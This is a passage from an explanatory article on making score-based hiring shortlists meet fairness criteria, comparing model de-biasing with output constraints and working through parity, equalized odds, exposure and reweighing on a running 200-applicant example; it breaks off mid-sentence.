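# Constraining the ranking or de-biasing the model: how to make screening decisions meet a fairness criterion

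## Screening by score, and the two places to intervene

Screening is the stage of a selection process where an organisation cuts a large pool of candidates down to a number that people can examine properly. Employers screen job applicants, universities screen prospective students, and recruiting platforms screen the profiles that match a search. Many of them now use a scoring model, which is software that gives each candidate a numerical score, and then rank the candidates by score. These models appeal partly because there are so many candidates to screen. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, puts the average job posting at more than 100 candidates.

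An organisation that screens this way may also have to meet a fairness criterion, a stated condition on how results for different groups, such as women and men, must compare. If the results fail the condition, the organisation can change the model to produce different scores, or keep the scores and apply a rule to the list it makes from them. The choice affects who gets shortlisted and what data the organisation needs, and often only one option is available.

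### From application to shortlist

An application contains a résumé, answers to a form, and sometimes a recorded interview or the log of a game that the applicant played. Software turns these into features, which are the measured properties that the model uses, such as years of experience, a degree, certain keywords or a gap between jobs. The model then combines the features into a score.

Sometimes a person writes the scoring formula. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of a university that adds up an applicant's school grades and two test results. In hiring, a developer more often fits a model to past cases, each of which pairs a person's features with a label, the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a typical process, in which the developer supplies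 current employees' résumés and data on their performance, such as sales numbers. The system finds keywords that the successful employees tended to use, and the resulting rules predict how good an employee a new applicant would be.

The system then sorts the applicants by score, which gives the ranking, and applies a cut-off, either a minimum score or a fixed number of places. The applicants who make the cut-off form the shortlist and go on to a recruiter or to the next stage. Applicant $i$ has features $x_i$ and score $s_i = f(x_i)$, and with $k$ places the shortlist is the $k$ applicants with the highest $s_i$. The recruiter reads the shortlist and formally decides whom to interview, but nobody may ever open the application ranked 150th. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on large language models, points out that the screening system can influence which applications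 get attention before any human review.

Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the shortlist has 20 places. The model's top 20 are 15 men and 5 women. According to the records, 60 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified.

One man in eight gets through, and one woman in sixteen. Whether that is unfair depends on the fairness criterion and on how far one trusts the records of who is qualified. Women are 40% of the pool, and a shortlist in that proportion would have 8 women, three more than this one. But women are 25% of the applicants recorded as qualified, and 5 of the 20 places matches that share exactly. At least 60 of the 80 applicants recorded as qualified will miss out whatever the employer does, because there are only 20 places.

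### Where unfairness can enter

Some of the bias enters before anyone applies. Advertising platforms can show a job advertisement mostly to men even when the employer asked for a neutral campaign, and the pool of 120 men and 80 women may already reflect that.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which the law restricts different treatment. An employer can delete it from the features and still leave many proxies, which are features that carry information about it. Career gaps are one example. Fabris and colleagues explain that gaps count against applicants, and that women have more of them because they do more of the caregiving. Names, spoken languages and the sound of a voice are also proxies. The software that extracts the features can also work less well for some groups, for instance when a speech tool fails to recognise an accent.

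Labels are harder to check because they look like facts. A supervisor's rating may reflect a stereotype about who is competent. Length of service seems more objective, but Fabris and colleagues note that groups who face more harassment at work may leave sooner, and a model trained to predict long service will then give their members lower scores. Even careful ratings leave a gap in the data. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) observe that an employer has performance data only for the people it hired, and at the outset has no way to learn how the others would have done.

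A model trained on accurate labels can still rank people wrongly. Zehlike and colleagues give an example with eight college applicants, six of whom end up in the training data by chance. The men among those six happen to rank above the women. A model can learn that pattern and rank a man whose true score is 6 above a woman whose true score is 8. Real training sets are far larger, but a small group within one faces a similar risk.

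The cut-off turns small differences in score into a yes or a no. If several women in the example rank just below 20th place, a shortlist of 30 would be much more balanced than a shortlist of 20, with no change to the model. The recruiters who then review the shortlist introduce other problems. They pay most attention to the top of the list, and some rely on the system's ordering more than they should. The next model then learns from the records of their decisions.

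These sources of unfairness also combine. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution in AI Hiring Applications* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues that a résumé parser may show no bias when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranking algorithm and filtering threshold. An organisation may therefore end up with a list of 15 men and 5 women and not know which component to repair. One practical advantage of adjusting the list itself is that it reflects the combined effect of all the earlier components.

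### The two interventions

Model de-biasing means changing the data, features, training or internal representations (the intermediate numbers a model computes between features and score) so that the scores themselves change. A new function $f'$ replaces $f$, and the system still sorts by score and takes the top $k$. An output constraint leaves $f$ unchanged and adds a rule, applied after scoring, that fixes how groups must be represented among those selected or ranked high. For example, instead of taking the top $k$, the system might take the highest-scoring set of $k$ candidates that includes at least $m$ women.

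With $m = 8$, the employer in the example keeps the 12 highest-scoring men and takes the 8 highest-scoring women. Three women replace the three lowest-scoring men on the old shortlist, and nobody's score changes. Zehlike and colleagues make a similar swap in their admissions example, where four of the eight applicants are women but the top four by score are three men and one woman. Replacing the lowest-scoring of those men with the next-highest-scoring woman gives two of each and lowers the group's total score from 47 to 45.

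With model de-biasing, the developer can't set a comparable number in advance. A developer might remove college names and career gaps from the features and retrain the model, which could change all 200 scores. The new top 20 might contain nine women or four, and the developer won't know until the model is run. The order among the women could also change, so that someone who ranked 30th of the 80 now comes first. If the old model undervalued her because of a career gap, de-biasing is meant to make this kind of correction. Reserving eight places for women would still have left her out, because the old model ranked 29 women above her.

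Computer scientists usually divide the field in three, by the moment at which a method acts. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, the paper that introduced IBM's toolkit of that name, sort its nine mitigation algorithms into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Research on large language models has since added intra-processing, which Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, describe as reducing bias in a trained model while it runs, with no further training. The categories map onto the two interventions like this:

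| Stage | What changes | Intervention | What the organisation must be able to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Training data, features or a language model's prompt | Model de-biasing | The data or text that goes in |
| In-processing | The learning procedure | Model de-biasing | The training code |
| Intra-processing | The trained model's behaviour as it runs | Model de-biasing | The model's internal workings |
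| Post-processing | The results made from the scores | Output constraint | The ranking, shortlist or cut-off |

The fit is good but not perfect. A handwritten formula has no training stage, so Zehlike and colleagues classify methods for such rankers by whether they change the distribution of scores, the scoring function or the ranked outcome. Changing the scoring function is clearly model de-biasing, and a rule about the outcome is clearly an output constraint. Adjusting the scores group by group is less clear-cut, and it leads to the harder of two borderline cases.

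### Two borderline cases

The easier one is training with a penalty on unequal outputs. Ordinarily a developer picks the $f$ that makes the smallest prediction error on past cases. With a penalty, the developer minimises

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{gap}(f),$$

where the gap might be the difference between the average scores of men and women in the training data, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters relative to accuracy. The penalty concerns outputs, so one might want to call it an output constraint. It still belongs with model de-biasing, because all the work is over before the first new applicant arrives. The finished model scores each person without anyone looking up that person's sex, and nothing adjusts the result afterwards. It follows that nothing enforces the result either. As Zehlike and colleagues put it, in-processing methods consider fairness only at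 training time and make no guarantee about new data, whereas post-processing can guarantee a group its share of visibility. If the 80 women in this pool differ from the women in the training data, the gap can come back.

Group-specific thresholds are harder to classify. The employer sets a different cut-off score for each group, which is the simplest output constraint. If the 12th-ranked man scores 74 and the 8th-ranked woman scores 68, cut-offs at those scores produce a shortlist of 12 men and 8 women. But the employer could get the same 20 people by adding six points to every woman's score and using 74 for everyone, since $f(x) + 6 \geq 74$ exactly when $f(x) \geq 68$. The employer would then arguably have a new model, one that takes sex as an input. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written mostly at LinkedIn, treats adjusting the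 scores and adjusting the thresholds as nearly equivalent.

The algebra is right, but the classification still holds. Under either description, the original $f$ is unchanged, and dropping the rule restores the old ranking. The rule needs only the scores and each applicant's sex. No choice of thresholds can put one woman ahead of another woman who outscored her, which retraining can easily do. The difference also matters to individuals. Hsu and colleagues cite work by Mendez and co-authors in which in-processing and post-processing methods, applied to meet the same fairness criterion, could give the same person significantly different predictions. It can matter in law too, because thresholds of this kind openly treat applicants differently by group.

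### Who can change what

All of this assumes that the organisation can change both the model and the list, which many cannot. Caton and Haas point out in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) that in-processing needs an optimisation function that someone can access and modify. Post-processing needs only the predictions and the protected attribute. An employer that buys its screening tool from a vendor usually has the predictions and little else.

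In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe such a buyer, a public college in Ontario that predicts which students will drop out. The setting is different, but the contractual situation is similar enough to apply here. Vendor contracts generally prohibit access to the model's training procedure, parameters and architecture. The buyer keeps the data it feeds in and the scores it gets back. Changing the inputs to a model one cannot inspect has unpredictable effects, which leaves the buyer with the scores and thresholds to adjust. Two of the six methods that McConvey and colleagues tried under these restrictions still favoured groups that were already ahead, because the implementations used group size to identify disadvantage. Sharma and Molamohammadi find a similar split in hiring, where vendors design the algorithms and employers choose the vendor and some of the configuration.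 Employers bear legal responsibility for the outcome but cannot inspect what they bought.

Employers that buy a screening model can sometimes have considerable influence over the model as well as its output. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments in April 2019, 15 offered custom or customisable products and 8 built models on data from the client's own employees. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as sales, retention or performance reviews. That choice gives the client a say in the labels, which is about as fundamental an influence on the model as anyone can have. Some vendors also de-biased their models before delivery by removing features that correlated with a protected attribute or giving them less weight. Those figures are old, but language models give employers another way to influence the scores. Defrance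 and colleagues count prompts among the data that pre-processing can change, so an employer that writes its own screening prompt can alter the scores without access to the model's parameters, even if it cannot easily predict how.

Companies that own their models are limited instead by effort. Hsu and colleagues observe that changes to training require a detailed understanding of each model and may not transfer to the next one, whereas a team can add a post-processing step to an existing model without knowing how the model works, and can remove it later. This is a large advantage for a firm with many models and one central fairness team.

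Output constraints, which are applied in post-processing, typically require the employer to know every applicant's group at the moment of selection. An employer that does not know which of its 200 applicants are women cannot reserve eight places for them. Pre-processing and in-processing methods typically need this information only during training, and a few do not need it at all. Sometimes someone else holds this information. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that an audit would need and have no obligation to share it. Fabris and colleagues describe one workaround, spatial partitioning, which estimates each applicant's probability of belonging to a group and promotes candidates on that basis. Because these are only estimates, the employer cannot be sure of selecting eight women.

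## Fairness criteria for a shortlist

Most fairness criteria for a shortlist compare a rate in one group with the same rate in another. They differ in which people the rate covers, and that choice can change whether a shortlist passes. For example, the shortlist of 15 men and 5 women fails one common criterion by a wide margin but can meet another exactly.

In the definitions below, $A$ is an applicant's group, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the applicant makes the shortlist, and $Y=1$ means that the applicant is qualified according to the employer's records. Those records may undercount qualified applicants in one group, but we treat them as correct for now.

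### Selection rates and qualified candidates

Demographic parity asks for the same selection rate in each group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman}).$$

The example fails the criterion because it shortlists 12.5% of the men and 6.25% of the women. Only a list of 12 men and 8 women would satisfy the criterion exactly, because it would shortlist 10% of each group.

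The four-fifths ratio is less strict. It divides the lowest group selection rate by the highest and compares the result with 0.8. Here the ratio is 0.5. Replacing one man with a woman raises it to 0.64. Replacing a second gives 13 men and 7 women, with selection rates of 10.8% and 8.75% and a ratio of 0.81, which passes. Changing two of the 20 places therefore turns a clear fail into a pass, which is awkward because the ratio carries legal weight in the United States.

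Neither criterion takes any notice of who is qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two that do. Equal opportunity compares selection rates among qualified candidates only:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman}, Y=1).$$

Suppose everyone on the shortlist is qualified. It then includes 15 of the 60 qualified men and 5 of the 20 qualified women, which is 25% of each, so it satisfies equal opportunity even though it fails demographic parity. Equalized odds adds the same condition for unqualified candidates ($Y=0$). This also holds, because none of the 60 unqualified men or 60 unqualified women is shortlisted.

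If the employer moves to 12 men and 8 women to achieve parity, the shortlist no longer satisfies equal opportunity. With all 20 still qualified, it includes 20% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women. The employer can satisfy both criteria only if the qualified men on the list outnumber the qualified women three to one, as they do in the pool. With 12 men, the list can therefore include at most 4 qualified women, and the other 4 women would have to be unqualified.

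Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on similar grounds. Parity lets an employer take qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the base rates differ, as they do here (50% of the men are qualified and 25% of the women). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, instead considers parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. I think the disagreement is mostly about the base rates. Ignoring the difference between 50% and 25% will seem odd to someone who believes those figures describe the applicants accurately, but someone who thinks unfair ratings or unequal training produced them won't want a criterion that carries the difference into the shortlist.

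### The impossibility results

It is optimistic to assume that everyone on the shortlist is qualified. Suppose instead that 12 of the 15 men and 4 of the 5 women are. Precision, the share of shortlisted candidates who are qualified, is then 80% in both groups, so a recruiter can trust the shortlist equally for men and women. The true positive rate, which equal opportunity compares, is also equal, at 20%, because the shortlist includes 12 of the 60 qualified men and 4 of the 20 qualified women. The false positive rate, the share of unqualified candidates who are shortlisted, is 5% for men (3 of 60) and 1.7% for women (1 of 60), so an unqualified man is three times as likely to be shortlisted as an unqualified woman.

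A better choice of cut-off can't remove that last gap while keeping the other two rates equal. Chouldechova showed that the false positive rate (FPR) follows from the base rate $p$, the precision (PPV) and the true positive rate (TPR):

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

For the men this gives $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = 5\%$, and for the women $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = 1.7\%$. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the base rates.

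The employer could equalise the false positive rates and give up equal precision. A shortlist of 14 men, 12 of them qualified, and 6 women, 4 of them qualified, meets equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 3.3% in both groups. But precision is 86% for the men and 67% for the women. A recruiter who learned this would have a reason to discount the women on the list.

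The one exception is when precision is 100%. The middle factor in the formula is then zero, and so is the false positive rate in every group, which is why the all-qualified shortlist had no conflict between these rates. A very short list of obvious candidates might come close to 100% precision, but a longer one probably won't.

| Shortlist | Four-fifths ratio | True positive rate (men, women) | False positive rate (men, women) | Precision (men, women) |
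|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 men, 5 women, all qualified | 0.50 | 25%, 25% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| 15 men, 5 women; 12 and 4 qualified | 0.50 | 20%, 20% | 5%, 1.7% | 80%, 80% |
| 14 men, 6 women; 12 and 4 qualified | 0.64 | 20%, 20% | 3.3%, 3.3% | 86%, 67% |
| 12 men, 8 women, all qualified | 1.00 | 20%, 40% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| 12 men, 8 women; 12 and 4 qualified | 1.00 | 20%, 20% | 0%, 6.7% | 100%, 50% |

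Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They treat a score as the probability that a person is qualified and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the men with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified, and likewise among the women, and so on for every score.
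- Balance for the positive class: qualified men and qualified women have the same average score.
- Balance for the negative class: unqualified men and unqualified women have the same average score.

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. The arithmetic for the example is short. Calibration means that the men's scores add up to 60, the number of qualified men, and the women's to 20. Let $x$ be the average score of qualified people and $y$ the average score of unqualified people, the same for both sexes. Then

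$$60x + 60y = 60, \qquad 20x + 60y = 20.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so the model would have to be certain and right about all 200 applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions nearly perfect. The theorem applies however one computes the scores, so de-biasing the model doesn't avoid this limit.

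Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, and its developer replied that its precision did not. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed so much, the tool could have equal precision for both groups and still have unequal error rates.

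### Criteria for an ordered list

The criteria so far don't depend on the shortlist's order, but recruiters read it from the top. An employer could shortlist 12 men and 8 women and put all 12 men first. Demographic parity would hold, but a recruiter who stopped after ten names would see no women.

Zehlike and colleagues therefore distinguish proportional representation in the top $k$ as a whole from representation in every prefix, meaning the first name, the first two, the first three and so on down to $k$. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, give an exact version. If the target distribution assigns group $a$ a share $p_a$, then for every prefix of length $i$ the number of its members must satisfy

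$$\lfloor p_a\, i \rfloor \;\le\; \text{count}_i(a) \;\le\; \lceil p_a\, i \rceil,$$

where the brackets round down on the left and up on the right. With a target of 40% women, there must be a woman in the first 3 places, two in the first 5, four in the first 10 and eight in the full 20.

A looser version treats the target as a statistical hypothesis. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) rejects a prefix only if random draws at the target rate would seldom produce so few members of the protected group. With a target of 40% and a 10% significance level, the rule requires at least one woman in the first 5 places and two in the first 9. The minimum for 20 places is five, because random draws would produce four or fewer women about 5% of the time but five or fewer about 13% of the time. The employer's original shortlist would therefore pass, provided that the five women weren't bunched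 near the bottom. A 40% target means eight women under the stricter rule and five under this one, so an employer that adopts a target also has to say how strictly it applies.

The proportion of women in the top $k$ can also vary with $k$, so an audit at one depth can be a poor guide to another. The same paper reports results from searches on XING, a German job platform, in January 2017. A search for "economist" returned 10% women in the top 10 and 27% in the top 40. For "market research analyst" the figures were 80% and 57%.

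To measure how far a list is from its target, Geyik and colleagues use skew, the natural logarithm of a group's actual share of the top $k$ divided by its target share. For the women in the example,

$$\text{skew} = \ln\frac{0.25}{0.40} = -0.47,$$

and for the men it is $\ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22$. Zero means on target. The logarithm puts a group with twice its target share as far from zero as a group with half of it. When there are many groups, one can report just the lowest skew and the highest.

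The same paper also combines the skews into one number for the whole ranking. At each prefix it averages them, weighting each group by its actual share, which at 20 places gives $0.25 \times (-0.47) + 0.75 \times 0.22 = 0.05$. It then averages over all the prefixes, with more weight on the early ones. The result is convenient for comparing algorithms but hard to interpret, because it does not show which group is under-represented. It also cannot reach zero when more than one group has a target share, because the first prefix contains only one person and therefore only one group.

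Exposure measures attention directly. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define a candidate's exposure as

$$\text{Exposure}(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the system places candidate $i$ at rank $j$, and $v_j$ is the attention that rank $j$ receives. The probabilities are there because a system may shuffle its ranking from one viewing to the next. For $v_j$ they use $1/\log(1+j)$, a standard discount in search engine research.

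In Singh and Joachims's example, three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts the men in the first three places. Singh and Joachims say that this gives the women 30% less exposure, but their formula gives 45% less, although the women's average relevance is just 0.03 lower. The employer's list of 12 men followed by 8 women has equal selection rates, but by the same formula the average woman on it also gets 43% less exposure than the average man.

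A fairness criterion can require equal average exposure for each group, or exposure in proportion to the group's average relevance. In the six-person example the two requirements are nearly the same, because the groups are nearly equal in relevance. When the groups' relevance differs a lot, equal exposure pushes weak candidates up the list. Both requirements depend on the discount matching how attention actually falls with rank. If a recruiter reads all 20 applications carefully, every candidate gets the same attention and the order hardly matters.

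### How the model treats one person

A woman whom the model marked down for a career gap may not care that the group totals came out right. Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, introduced, requires that similar people get similar treatment. Let $d(x,y)$ measure how different two applicants are for the purpose of this job, from 0 to 1, and let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of each outcome for applicant $x$. The condition is

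$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair of applicants,}$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no shortlist, $D$ is just the difference between the two applicants' chances. If they differ by 0.05, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points.

An ordinary cut-off usually fails this condition because it gives the 20th applicant a chance of 1 and the 21st a chance of 0, however close they are. Meeting it usually requires some kind of lottery near the boundary. A lottery that gave all 200 applicants a 10% chance would also meet it, but would be useless for finding good employees. Choosing $d$ is the bigger difficulty. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the measure is among the hardest parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply one.

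Counterfactual invariance avoids comparing different people by comparing one person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it as

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $X(z)$ is the application that this person would have submitted if the protected attribute had been $z$ and everything else had stayed fixed. The score must not change when only the signals of the protected attribute change. Those signals include proxies: if a woman has a career gap that she wouldn't have had as a man, the gap belongs to the part of the application that changes.

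*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of résumés written to have the same qualifications but different demographic signals, since real applications don't come in such pairs. It counts how often a language model declines to prefer either résumé. Many real systems have to choose one, so for those the criterion is instead that each group wins about half the time. This is a much weaker test, because a model that always picked the woman for engineering jobs and always picked the man for an equal number of sales jobs would score exactly 50%, even though sex decided every case.

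*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) ranks each candidate with and without added signals, and records the change in score, the change in rank and the share of candidates who cross the cut-off. A small change in score can still change the ranking. In the paper's illustrative data, signals that the candidate was an older woman with a disability moved the average score by only 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, but candidates moved 5.3 places on average in a ranking of 100, and 3.2% of them crossed the boundary of the top 10. Because the test ranks each altered résumé only against others with the same alteration, a model that lowered all their scores by the same amount would leave every rank unchanged, and the penalty would show only in the change in score.

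### Outcomes and treatment

Demographic parity, the four-fifths ratio, equal opportunity, equalized odds, precision, prefix representation, skew and group exposure are criteria on outcomes, meaning the pattern of decisions. An auditor could check nearly all of them without seeing a résumé or the model, using a table of 200 rows that gives each applicant's sex, recorded qualification and place in the ranking. Individual fairness and counterfactual invariance are criteria on treatment, meaning what the model does with one person's application. Checking them requires a measure of similarity or an answer to a "what if" question.

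A model can meet a fairness criterion for treatment and still fail one for outcomes. Suppose the employer ranks applicants by an anonymous work-sample test and an applicant's sex has no effect on the answers. Changing the name on an application then doesn't change the ranking. If the 15 best results belong to men and the next 5 to women, the shortlist still has a four-fifths ratio of 0.5. Dwork and colleagues describe a more extreme case with loan advertisements. To illustrate it with round numbers, suppose a minority makes up 10 people in 100, and 9 of those 10 have low credit scores, as do 9 of the other 90. Showing the better offer to everyone with a high score treats similar people identically, but the offer reaches 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority.

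A biased model can also meet a fairness criterion. For example, a model might take ten points off any résumé that names a women's college and add ten to any that lists a women's professional association. The two effects could cancel and leave 15 qualified men and 5 qualified women on the shortlist, as before. Equal opportunity and equalized odds would hold, but the shortlist would include the wrong five women. Dwork and colleagues mention a cruder version, in which firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take little care to invite the strongest ones.

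In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) found some evidence of such cancelling in real models. They had language models score about 60,000 synthetic résumés, then separated the effect of sex or race that passes through education, experience, names and addresses from a remaining "direct" effect. In 6 of 120 test cases, the two effects ran in opposite directions and left almost no overall difference between groups. In another 6, the only effect they detected ran through education and experience, which an employer might be able to defend. I would treat these counts as rough because the method doesn't separate the paths cleanly. It also found a direct effect in 49 of 80 cases where the résumé never stated the person's sex or race, which the model could only have picked up from names and other text.

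Individual fairness guarantees demographic parity under some conditions. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in selection rates that individual fairness allows equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is roughly how far the members of one group would have to shift to make it look like the other. In the example, if qualified applicants count as identical to each other and completely different from unqualified ones, a quarter of the women would have to become qualified to match the men, so the gap can reach 25 percentage points. If the base rates were equal, the largest allowed gap would be zero, and individually fair selection would also satisfy demographic parity.

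Veitch and colleagues have a similar theorem for counterfactual invariance, in which the fairness criterion depends on the direction of causation. If being qualified affects what appears in the application, an invariant model satisfies equalized odds. If the contents of the application cause the outcome, it satisfies demographic parity, provided that people were not selected into the data based on both group and outcome. Data on job applicants often violate that condition, because people decide whether to apply partly based on their perceived chances. The converse of the theorem doesn't hold, since a model can satisfy the group criterion and still score particular people differently if their group were changed.

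When the groups do differ, demographic parity conflicts with the similar-treatment rule. *Fairness Through Awareness* suggests requiring demographic parity and relaxing the similar-treatment rule between groups while keeping it within each group. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that the most accurate predictor under demographic parity typically has to use group membership, so two people with identical features may get different predictions. Reserving eight places for women is a simple version of the same compromise, since it keeps the model's order within each sex but can shortlist a woman with a score that would exclude a man.

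## De-biasing the model: data, training and representations

Methods for changing a model's scores range from deleting a column from the data to altering a language model's internal activations while it processes a résumé. Methods that intervene deeper in the model can deal with more of the proxies, but none can guarantee an employer eight women on a list of 20.

### Deleting the attribute

The simplest method is to remove sex from the features and retrain. The new model gives the same score to two applicants whose data differ only in that field. Selection rates for men and women can still differ, because proxies for sex remain among the features.

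Take career gaps. Suppose 24 of the 80 women and 6 of the 120 men have one, and a blind model rejects everyone with a gap. It then selects from the other 56 women and 114 men at the same rate $r$. The selection rate is $0.70r$ for women and $0.95r$ for men, so the four-fifths ratio is

$$\frac{0.70\,r}{0.95\,r} = 0.74.$$

This is below 0.8 however long the shortlist is, although the model never received anyone's sex and treats men and women with employment gaps alike. The developer could also delete the gaps, but employment dates would still reveal them. Each deletion also removes some information about who is qualified.

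Résumés without names still contain many other proxies for ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated 100 nameless résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, without changing the qualifications. Language models could identify ethnicity and gender from these details, with F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender, where 1 means no mistakes.

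The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages listed. They inferred gender by combining several weak clues. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 0.47 on gender with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering added as well, and 0.98 once hobbies were also included. Deleting any single field would still have left clues to gender.

The added details changed outcomes as well. Eighteen models scored every version, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The best and worst groups differed by 6 to 7 percentage points on average, with Chinese men ranking highest and Malay women lowest. The markers were deliberately stereotyped, so these figures measure how easily such details sway a model and don't estimate discrimination in real hiring. Some markers may also indicate ability, as a robotics club might for a technical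 job. But when the versions differed only in the stated language, which no job required, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models given this test.

### Reweighing and repairing the training data

Instead of hiding the attribute, a developer can use it to correct the training data. Reweighing, a method by Kamiran and Calders, keeps every past case and every label but changes how much each case counts:

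1. Sort the past cases by group and label.
2. For each combination, work out how many cases there would be if group and label were unrelated.
3. Divide that expected number by the actual number to get the weight.
4. Train the model as usual, but multiply each case's error by its weight.

In symbols, the weight for group $a$ and label $y$ is

$$w(a,y) = \frac{\Pr(A=a)\,\Pr(Y=y)}{\Pr(A=a,\;Y=y)}.$$

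If the employer's training data had the same make-up as the pool of 200, the weights would be:

| Past cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
| Unqualified men | 60 | 72 | 1.2 |
| Qualified women | 20 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Unqualified women | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |

A qualified woman now counts twice as much as a qualified man, and the weighted base rate is 40% for both sexes. Defrance and colleagues note that this helps only if the model can take weights. For models that can't, *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) describes drawing a new training set at random in which combinations with higher weights appear more often. Relabelling, or "massaging", is more intrusive because it changes some of the labels. According to *Fairness in Machine Learning*, reweighing can keep accuracy higher than either relabelling or deleting the attribute.

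Reweighing makes group and label unrelated in the weighted data, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions will be unrelated to group. Suppose a skills test perfectly separates qualified from unqualified applicants. A model that learns this rule makes no errors in training, so weighting the errors changes nothing, and the model still approves 50% of the men and 25% of the women. The weights matter only where the features leave some doubt about who is qualified. *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naive Bayes* (2022) cites a more general proof that predictions can discriminate even when the training data are unbiased.

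When the weights do change the predictions, they may improve results for one group and worsen them for the other. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets with accurate labels. Where base rates differed, reweighing narrowed the gap between the groups' miss rates (the share of true cases that the model fails to pick out), but partly because the model missed more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group made up a fifth of the data, its miss rate rose by six percentage points, which accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the rise.

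In the pool of 200, the men have the higher base rate, so qualified men would be disadvantaged. If the records understate how many women are qualified, the same shift could correct for that, but the simulations don't cover this case.

A developer can also adjust the features. The disparate impact remover, by Feldman and co-authors, shifts a feature's values until both groups have the same distribution, while keeping the order within each group. A woman with the median experience among women then gets the same value as a man with the median among men. The model can still learn to prefer more experienced applicants. But the method requires knowing each new applicant's group, and if it adjusts features one at a time, combinations of features can still differ between men and women.

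### Representations that leave the attribute out

A more ambitious approach is to convert each application into a new set of numbers, a representation $R$, that contains no information about the attribute $A$. If $R$ is independent of $A$, then for any selection rule $g$

$$\Pr(g(R)=1 \mid A=\text{man}) = \Pr(g(R)=1 \mid A=\text{woman}),$$

because the rule has nothing else to go on. This is demographic parity, and it holds for every score and cut-off that anyone later builds on $R$. One team could prepare the representation and let other teams train whatever they liked. If $R$ is instead independent of $A$ among qualified applicants, and also among unqualified ones, the same reasoning gives equalized odds.

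These guarantees concern probabilities, so they don't ensure that a particular shortlist of 20 names will pass the four-fifths test. If $R$ is perfectly independent of sex, a shortlist built on it is, with respect to sex, a random draw from the pool, with eight women on average. Only a list with seven, eight or nine women passes, and a random draw of 20 from this pool has about a 53% chance of being one. The employer would fail the test on nearly half of its shortlists, sometimes with too few women and sometimes with too many.

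Developers also have to settle for approximate independence. LFR, short for learned fair representations, is a method by Zemel and co-authors that describes each applicant as a mixture of a few prototypes, which are typical points among the applicants' features. Training minimises

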